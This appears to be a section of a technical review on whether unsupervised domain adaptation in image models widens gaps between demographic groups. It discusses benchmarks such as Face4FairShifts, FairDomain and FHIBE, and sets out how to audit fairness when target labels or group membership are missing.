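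Like the street-scene work on class balancing, *FREDOM* (Truong, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses "fairness" to mean equal errors between kinds of object, not between people. "Person" is one of its minority classes, which cover few pixels, so the method might help a car detect pedestrians, but it doesn't check whether the car detects some pedestrians less often than others.

### Faces in a style the model has never seen

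The Face4FairShifts benchmark by Lin and colleagues has faces in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image for attributes such as age, gender, race and glasses, and a majority vote decided each label.

The link between two attributes changes from style to style. Lin and colleagues measured this with correlations and a ratio called disparate impact. If 10 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men in one style have glasses, the ratio is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as unfair. All the photographs come from CelebA, where older people are disproportionately men. A model that learns to use gender as a clue to age may therefore make more mistakes on cartoons or sketches.

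In the main fairness test, a model trains on three styles and then has to recognise elderly people in a fourth, which is not used during training. This is harder than unsupervised domain adaptation, where the model also trains on unlabelled target images. The table gives the average over the four held-out styles. The gap is the difference in equalized odds, in percentage points, between women and men or between Black people and others.

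| Method | Accuracy, test by gender | Gender gap | Accuracy, test by race | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCR (the method of An and colleagues) | 78.9% | 14.3 | 72.3% | 16.9 |
| EIIL | 76.1% | 15.2 | 69.1% | 15.3 |
| FVAE | 74.6% | 15.4 | 72.8% | 17.7 |
| FATDM | 81.4% | 15.2 | 73.3% | 14.5 |
| FLAIR | 82.3% | 14.8 | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| FEDORA | 82.2% | 13.2 | 74.5% | 14.6 |

No method removed the gap, and the more accurate methods did not have clearly smaller gaps. The comparison did not include a model trained without a fairness method, so it is unclear whether these methods narrowed the gaps.

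Fairness seems harder to achieve on an unseen style. Other fairness methods, trained and tested on a mix of all four styles, had a demographic parity gap between women and men of 7 to 9 points. When the test style was held out of training, the gap was 12.5 points for the best method and about 15 for the worst. The two tests used different methods, so the change of style may not explain the whole increase.

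Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on this benchmark. In a separate test that did not measure fairness, two methods recognised elderly people with 88.2 percent accuracy, but their F1 scores were 3.8 and 46.3 percent. The lower-scoring model must have identified hardly any elderly people, or labelled many others as elderly. A model that labels nobody as elderly would show no gap between women and men on any of these fairness measures.

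### Eye scans of the same patients

The most direct evidence on plain adaptation comes from eye images. In *FairDomain*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024) collected two kinds of image of the back of the eye from the same patients. The source domain is en face images, taken with a scanner that specialist clinics use, and the target domain is scanning laser ophthalmoscopy (SLO) images.

Because the patients are the same, group shares and disease frequency are the same in both domains. Any change in the gaps must come from the images or the method. There is also no difference in group shares that would make alignment rely less on race or sex.

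One task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Model and images | Asian | Black | White | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, en face | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.815 | 0.806 | 0.727 |
| Source-only, SLO | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.524 | 0.539 | 0.501 |
| Adapted with CGDM, SLO | 0.662 | 0.604 | 0.671 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| Adapted with CDTrans, SLO | 0.658 | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.579 |
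| CDTrans with a fairness module, SLO | 0.663 | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.589 |

Tian and colleagues write that group disparities generally grow when the source model is applied to the target images, but in their glaucoma results the disparities shrank. The gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups fell from 0.085 to 0.044, and the gap between non-Hispanic and Hispanic patients fell from 0.079 to 0.038. These smaller gaps are hardly an improvement, since the model was close to guessing for everyone.

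Adaptation then improved the scores of every group. The racial gap stayed at 0.044 with CDTrans and widened to 0.067 with CGDM. The gap between non-Hispanic and Hispanic patients widened to 0.056 with CDTrans and 0.066 with CGDM. The gap between women and men never exceeded 0.012.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Hispanic patients make up 4 percent of the dataset, so if the test set has the same mix, about 80 of its 2,000 patients are Hispanic. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the AUC for this group is then about 0.06, which is larger than most of the changes.

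The fairness module changes which parts of the image the network attends to based on the patient's group, so it needs that group as an input for each diagnosis. It had a small effect on glaucoma detection, leaving the racial gap at 0.044 and narrowing the gap for Hispanic patients from 0.056 to 0.049, which was still wider than before adaptation.

Tian and colleagues summarise their results with an equity-scaled score,

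AUC / (1 + sum over groups of |overall AUC − group AUC|).

This score can improve even as the gap between groups grows. For ethnicity, it rose from 0.517 to 0.600 with CDTrans because the gain in overall AUC more than offset the wider gap.

Another task was to outline two parts of the optic nerve head, the cup and the rim around it. The scores are Dice coefficients, which run from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. CBST and DAFormer are both adaptation methods, and CBST uses self-training with class balancing.

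| Part and model, SLO images | Asian | Black | White | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, source-only | 0.703 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.037 |
| Cup, CBST | 0.773 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.021 |
| Cup, DAFormer | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.802 | 0.022 |
| Rim, source-only | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Rim, CBST | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.719 | 0.069 |
| Rim, DAFormer | 0.334 | 0.345 | 0.329 | 0.016 |

CBST narrowed the racial gap for the cup but more than doubled it for the rim. DAFormer had the smallest gap for the rim because it made the outlines worse for everyone.

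The gains from adaptation follow a more regular pattern than the gaps between groups. White patients, who make up about three quarters of both datasets, gained most in all seven cases where plain adaptation raised the scores, including two with PixMatch. The margin was only 0.001 with CDTrans, but it was large for the rim with CBST, where scores rose by 0.220 for White patients, 0.178 for Black patients and 0.154 for Asian patients. For the cup, White patients started with the lowest score, so their larger gain narrowed the gap.

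This is consistent with the worry that adaptation favours the majority, but doesn't prove it. The seven cases share two sets of patients, and the source-only model for the outlines had a different architecture from at least some of the adapted ones. Tian and colleagues did not vary the pretrained backbone, so the results do not show where the gaps came from.

### Skin and chest images

Skin images show a sensitive attribute, skin tone. *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) warns that training on a narrow range of skin tones can lead to missed cancers in people with darker skin. According to its review of earlier work, adversarial adaptation is effective for telling melanomas from ordinary moles, but that result concerns accuracy, not gaps between groups.

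*CIRCLe* (2022) tests classifiers on skin types absent from their training data. A baseline classifier trained on the two lightest of six skin types was 15.9 percent accurate on the third type, and its accuracy fell steadily to 9.0 percent on the darkest. CIRCLe adds a term that discourages features from changing with skin colour, and it was more accurate than the baseline on each of these four types. As with Face4FairShifts, the model trains without any images from the target groups, so this is not a test of unsupervised adaptation.

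The size of a gap also depends on how researchers define the groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) found that fairness scores on two skin datasets depended on how skin colour was categorised. Suppose a model is 90 percent accurate for light skin, 88 percent for medium and 70 percent for dark, with equal numbers of each. The gap is 11 points if light skin is compared with the rest, but 19 if dark skin is. An adaptation method could appear to narrow the gap under one division and widen it under the other.

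The chest X-ray comparisons of how new layers on frozen backbones perform across groups used labelled images, so they do not show what adaptation without labels would do. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, the largest recent study of medical adaptation, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods on brain scans, chest X-rays and the eye images from *FairDomain*, but they did not report results by group.

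Xiong and colleagues found that a good adapted model usually existed. When they used target labels to pick the best one, its balanced accuracy averaged 84.5 percent over eleven pairs of domains, compared with 87.5 percent for target-supervised models. But a developer has to pick without target labels. They tested 13 methods for doing this, and none was consistently reliable. Even when they chose the best method for each pair in hindsight, the model it selected was on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best available one.

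The largest shortfall, 10.6 points, occurred when the target images were chest X-rays of children. Label frequencies also differed sharply in this case, with pneumonia in about 23 percent of the source images and 73 percent of the children's.

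## How to audit an adapted model when target labels are missing

A developer who adapts a model without target labels can count its predictions in the target domain but not its errors. Tests on the frozen backbone can't replace counting the adapted model's predictions, because adaptation usually changes the features. The developer can't determine some properties of the adapted model without new labels, though a fairly small number can reveal a large gap.

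### Fair and unfair models that look the same

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, give an example in which source data cannot reveal a gap in the target domain. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has one measurement, x. In the source domain, x averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. In the target domain, a fault adds an unknown amount g to every measurement in group 1. A linear model gives each person the score

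b₀ + b₁x + b₂a,

where a is the group number. In the target domain, the average score is b₀ for group 0 and b₀ + b₁(1 + g) + b₂ for group 1, so the gap is

|b₁ + b₁g + b₂|.

With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, the gap is the absolute value of g. The model is fair if g is 0 and has a gap of 0.5 if g is 0.5. The source data are identical in both cases, so no test on them can distinguish the two.

This gap is a difference in average scores, a form of demographic parity. An auditor can measure it on unlabelled target data if each person's group is known, because it depends only on the groups and the model's predictions. Measuring gaps in error rates also requires true labels. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 photographs from poorer homes "soap". If those 50 are the only ones that show soap, the true positive rate is 100 percent. If only 25 of them show soap and so do 25 of the others, the rate is 50 percent.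 The images and predictions could be the same in both cases.

Error-rate gaps between groups are sure to carry over from the source domain only if, within each group, the model's features for pictures with soap have the same distribution in both domains, and so do its features for pictures without soap. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this condition without target labels.

Another simulation covered flu diagnosis at sites that differed in the patients' ages and the quality of temperature readings. A model adapted by leaving out temperature kept its accuracy at the new sites but had larger gaps in error rates between groups than the unadapted model. Stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence that adaptation has been fair.

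### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, so that it was right on 80 percent of the images it labeled with 80 percent confidence, an auditor could estimate its accuracy for each group by averaging its confidence on that group's images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that every estimate of accuracy made without target labels depends on an assumption about how the source and target domains differ.

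Suppose a model labels a picture "soap" whenever it shows a pale block beside a basin. In the source domain, half the pictures show soap, and the block appears in 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. In the target domain, the block appears in 84 percent of all pictures. Such scenes may be more common there, with a picture containing a block as likely to show soap as before, in which case the model's accuracy is 77 percent. Or soap itself may be more common, appearing in 90 percent of pictures and looking the same as before, in which case the accuracy is 88 percent. Both explanations fit all the available data, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one will be wrong under the other.

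Neural networks also tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes methods that correct for this, and argues that existing ones struggle when some classes are rare, as they often are in medical images. Adapted models may be even harder to correct, because SHOT and Tent train a model to be more confident whether or not it is right. A correction learned on source images before adaptation may therefore no longer apply.

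### Guessing who belongs to which group

Group membership is often missing too. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) attributes this to privacy and data protection law and to people's reluctance to disclose it. Auditors often guess group membership instead, using software that classifies faces or clues such as a person's surname and address.

How accurately a classifier can predict people's demographic group depends on the group and the type of image. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports tests in which the face classifier FairFace recognised gender correctly in 97 to 100 percent of cases, but recognised only 70 to 80 percent of White faces as White. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' sex from medical images, with an AUC of about 0.98 on chest X-rays and 0.64 on photographs of the retina.

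Random errors in group labels make a gap look smaller, but errors related to the model's decisions can make it look much larger. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and refuses everyone in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The true approval rates are 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood would measure rates of 100 and 0 percent, a gap of 100 points.

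The same can happen with images. If an occupation recogniser uses long hair as a sign that someone is a nurse, and the auditor's software uses it as a sign that someone is a woman, their errors will coincide. This is more likely if both were built on the same backbone.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood would count as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in this example because approval depends only on neighbourhood. In another of their examples, the lender slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. Assigning people to the majority group gives 46 points, and using probabilities gives 18. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) describes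 a LinkedIn system that uses probabilities this way.

A classifier that guesses group membership more accurately does not necessarily give a better estimate of the gap between groups. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) trained several classifiers to guess gender from census data, then used the guesses to measure how much an income predictor's true positive rate differed between women and men. The true difference was 11.5 points.

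| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 points |
| Small neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 points |

The least accurate classifier came closest.

When a classifier has to guess people's gender, the measured gap depends on how its errors are distributed as well as how many it makes. Suppose women and men each make up half of the people who should get a positive answer, the true gap between them is 30 points, and the classifier's errors are unrelated to the audited model's predictions. If the classifier gets 20 percent of each group wrong, the measured gap is 18 points. If it makes the same number of errors by getting 40 percent of the women wrong and none of the men,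 the measured gap is about 21 points. Awasthi and colleagues prove that under some conditions, the best classifier for this purpose is the one whose errors are most unevenly distributed.

They also prove that no guesser can usefully estimate this kind of gap without some examples whose true label and true group are both known. An auditor should therefore record both for the same people.

Recent work gives little reason to trust guessed labels more. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that guessed race can hide real disparities or create false ones. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tests a method that uses guessed race to measure income disparities across three contrasts between racial groups. The estimate was close for the contrast that the guesses captured best (0.034, against a true value of 0.028) but far off for the other two.

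Guessing also raises ethical problems. Awasthi and colleagues warn that misgendering people can harm them, and that a company may later use a classifier built for an audit for other purposes. They still consider rough estimates worthwhile when these help win resources for a proper audit.

### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a model is right on a share p₁ of one group's images and p₂ of another's. The standard approximation for the number of labelled images needed from each group is

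n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the stated size.

For accuracies of 80 and 70 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 images per group. For 80 and 75 percent, it is about 1,090, so halving the gap nearly quadruples the number of images needed.

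Measuring a gap in true positive rates takes more images because only those that show the object count. If a fifth of the photographs show soap, finding 290 with soap means labelling about 1,450 per group. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the target images and the auditor can't tell the groups apart in advance, the total is about 14,500. Knowing the groups beforehand and sampling each one separately avoids most of this labelling.

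Measuring a gap precisely is harder than detecting it. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example in which two groups have true positive rates of 95 and 90 percent, the smaller group contains a fifth of the people, and a fifth of each group is positive. Estimating the five-point gap to within one point, with 95 percent probability, takes at least 96,000 labels. When the paper estimated gaps on real datasets using 50 to 200 labels, many estimates were two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

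The number of groups grows quickly when an audit combines attributes. Two sexes, four ranges of skin tone and three age bands give 24 groups, which would need about 7,000 labels at 290 per group. Even if the model treated all groups equally, about 14 of the 276 possible pairs would differ significantly at the 5 percent level by chance, so the auditor should choose the main comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold.

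A significance test against a gap of zero may also be the wrong test. With enough images, even a half-point gap becomes significant, while a small audit can miss a ten-point gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tests whether the gap exceeds a limit set beforehand. If the limit is five points, a confidence interval from 6 to 14 shows a violation, and one from 1 to 4 shows that the model is within the limit. An interval from −2 to 12 is inconclusive, even though it includes zero.

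### Getting more from a few labels

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that annotating a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes. At that rate, labelling 290 images from each of two groups would take 19 to 145 hours.

The Infairness method reduces the number of labelled cases needed by also using unlabelled ones. Within each group, it uses the labelled cases to estimate how the true label depends on the model's score and on other information, such as age or insurance type. It then estimates the label of each unlabelled case and calculates error rates from these estimates. Unlike pseudo-labels, the estimates are probabilities derived from human labels.

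Gao and Gronsbell tested the method on a model that detects depression from hospital discharge notes, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. The method needed at least 43.5 percent fewer labels than an ordinary audit to reach the same precision. A similar reduction would lower 290 images per group to about 164, but the size of the reduction depends on how well the scores and other information predict the true label.

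The labelled cases have to be a random sample from the same pool as the unlabelled ones, or a random sample within each group, so labels from the source domain don't qualify. Labelling only the images that are difficult for the model would also bias the result, unless the auditor corrects for how they were chosen. The method also requires each person's group, so it doesn't solve the problem of having to guess group membership.

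Ji and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that can work with even fewer labels. It adjusts the model's scores separately for each group, using a curve of a fixed form. With 20 labels, it can estimate gaps much more accurately than the labels alone would allow. But when Gao and Gronsbell simulated a case that violated its assumptions, the method made the model look fairer than it was. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70 percent of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40 percent of the time with 1,000, because the additional labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

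### Separating the backbone's part from the rest

An auditor who can measure a gap still needs a comparison to find out whether the backbone caused it. The design below combines the control backbones from Salman et al. with the source-only, adapted and target-supervised models from Prabhu et al.

The auditor starts with a biased backbone and a control backbone that are as similar as possible apart from the bias under study. They build a source-only, an adapted and a target-supervised model from each, using the same images and training settings. They then measure the gap between groups for all six models on the same labelled target images, none of which were used to train the target-supervised models.

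Here is an example with invented gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points.

| | Source-only | Adapted | Target-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased backbone | 30 | 24 | 14 |
| Control backbone | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 2 |

The bottom row measures bias transfer. The biased backbone adds 12 points to the gap before adaptation and 8 afterwards. The effect of adaptation on this contribution is the difference in differences:

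(gap with biased backbone, adapted − source-only) − (gap with control backbone, adapted − source-only).

Here it is (24 − 30) − (16 − 18) = −4, so adaptation has removed a third of the backbone's contribution. It also reduced the gap with the control backbone by 2 points, a reduction unrelated to the bias under study. Of the remaining 24 points, 16 would also occur with the control backbone. The target-supervised models show that target labels would remove most of the backbone's contribution but still leave a gap of at least 12 points.

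A difference in differences can be zero even when bias was transferred. If the biased backbone added 12 points both before and after adaptation, the result would be zero because adaptation had left all of the bias in place. The auditor therefore also has to report the bottom row.

The audit should report the gaps between groups with their sign, so that a switch from favouring men to favouring women counts as a change. It should also report each group's rate.

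The comparison assumes that, without the bias, adaptation would have changed the gap by the same amount with both backbones. This may be wrong if one backbone is also more accurate or was pretrained on more images. Results can also vary from one training run to the next. To test the effect of biased labels on medical classifiers, Jones and Glocker trained ten models on biased labels and ten on clean ones. An audit of backbones could likewise repeat the adaptation many times, ideally with several separately pretrained versions of each backbone, since repeating only the adaptation misses chance differences from pretraining.

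Testing every model on the same images reduces the number of labels needed, because only the images on which the models disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that on 10 percent of each group's images, one of the two adapted models is right and the other is wrong. Detecting a five-point difference between their accuracy gaps then takes about 630 images per group. With separate test images for each model, and accuracies of 80 and 75 percent, it would take about 2,200.

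Errors in guessed group membership also matter less in this comparison. If they are unrelated to the models' predictions, they shrink every gap in the table by the same factor, so the comparison understates the effect but keeps its direction. This no longer holds if the guesses rely on the biased backbone, because their errors may match one model's errors more closely than the other's.

Most companies couldn't pretrain a large backbone twice for an audit, but they could use a smaller pair of backbones, or compare two public ones and accept a weaker conclusion. A company that only wants to know whether its product is fair needs labels from the target domain and results for each group, rather than this design.

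### Test images collected with consent

To avoid guessing which groups people belong to, an auditor needs test images of people who have stated their own attributes. Sony AI released such a collection, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. They gave their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and were paid at least their country's minimum wage for their time. They can withdraw consent later, and Sony then removes their pictures and tells users to delete the old version.

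The photographs cost about $308,500 to collect. Quality control, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, and neither figure includes the work of 25 staff.

Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) describes several biases that tests on FHIBE have exposed in models, such as misgendering people because of their hairstyles and linking African ancestry with rural settings. The photographs also come with details of lighting, weather and camera, so an auditor can check whether a gap between groups persists under similar conditions.

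FHIBE is still small for detailed comparisons. Its designers planned for 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, which leaves an average of about 206 images and 40 people for each. Several images of one person also provide less information than the same number of images of different people. Hutiri and Hoag report that younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry are overrepresented, while older people and people with lighter skin tones are underrepresented. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part.

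The terms of use allow training only to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, so using the photographs as unlabelled target images for an ordinary product would probably break them. They also forbid predicting the participants' gender or race, which seems to rule out attribute probes, and testing tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition and some uses in education and work.

Even a perfectly balanced FHIBE would not replace labels from the developer's target domain. A face detector might work equally well for everyone in FHIBE and still fail more often for darker-skinned people under the lights of a particular shop. Public benchmarks are more useful for checking the audit method. With Face4FairShifts by Lin and colleagues, a researcher could hide the labels for one image style, adapt a model to it, estimate the gap with a few hundred labels, and then check the estimate against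 the rest.

### What to document, and what the law requires

Readers of an audit need to know how the auditors assigned people to groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that missing group labels can change both the measured disparities and the remedy that an audit recommends. It calls for a baseline that shows how much the results vary even without missing labels, so that readers can separate this variation from the effect of the missing labels. It also calls for results for each group, since an average can make a model that got worse for everyone look fairer.

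For an adapted model, the documentation should also name the exact version of every pretrained network, including any that supplied pseudo-labels and were then discarded. It should state where the source and target images came from, and how many target labels the developer used to choose settings or test the result. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a reported gap was measured in the target domain or assumed to carry over from the source.

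Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, anyone who substantially modifies a "high-risk" AI system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the legal duties of its provider. High-risk systems include many medical devices and hiring tools. The provider must examine the data for possible biases. The provider's technical documentation must explain how it used or modified pretrained systems from others, and how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. A developer without target labels will find it hard to report that accuracy.

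The EU AI Act allows providers to process sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only under strict conditions. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so developers need to check which dates apply to their system. An app that recognises soap and stoves would probably not count as high-risk.

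Anti-discrimination law can also require a company to provide evidence about groups it is not allowed to record. When Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018, American credit-card and car lenders had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but they could not require applicants to state their race. Regulators guessed applicants' race from surnames and addresses, and used these guesses to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that the guesses tended to exaggerate disparities.
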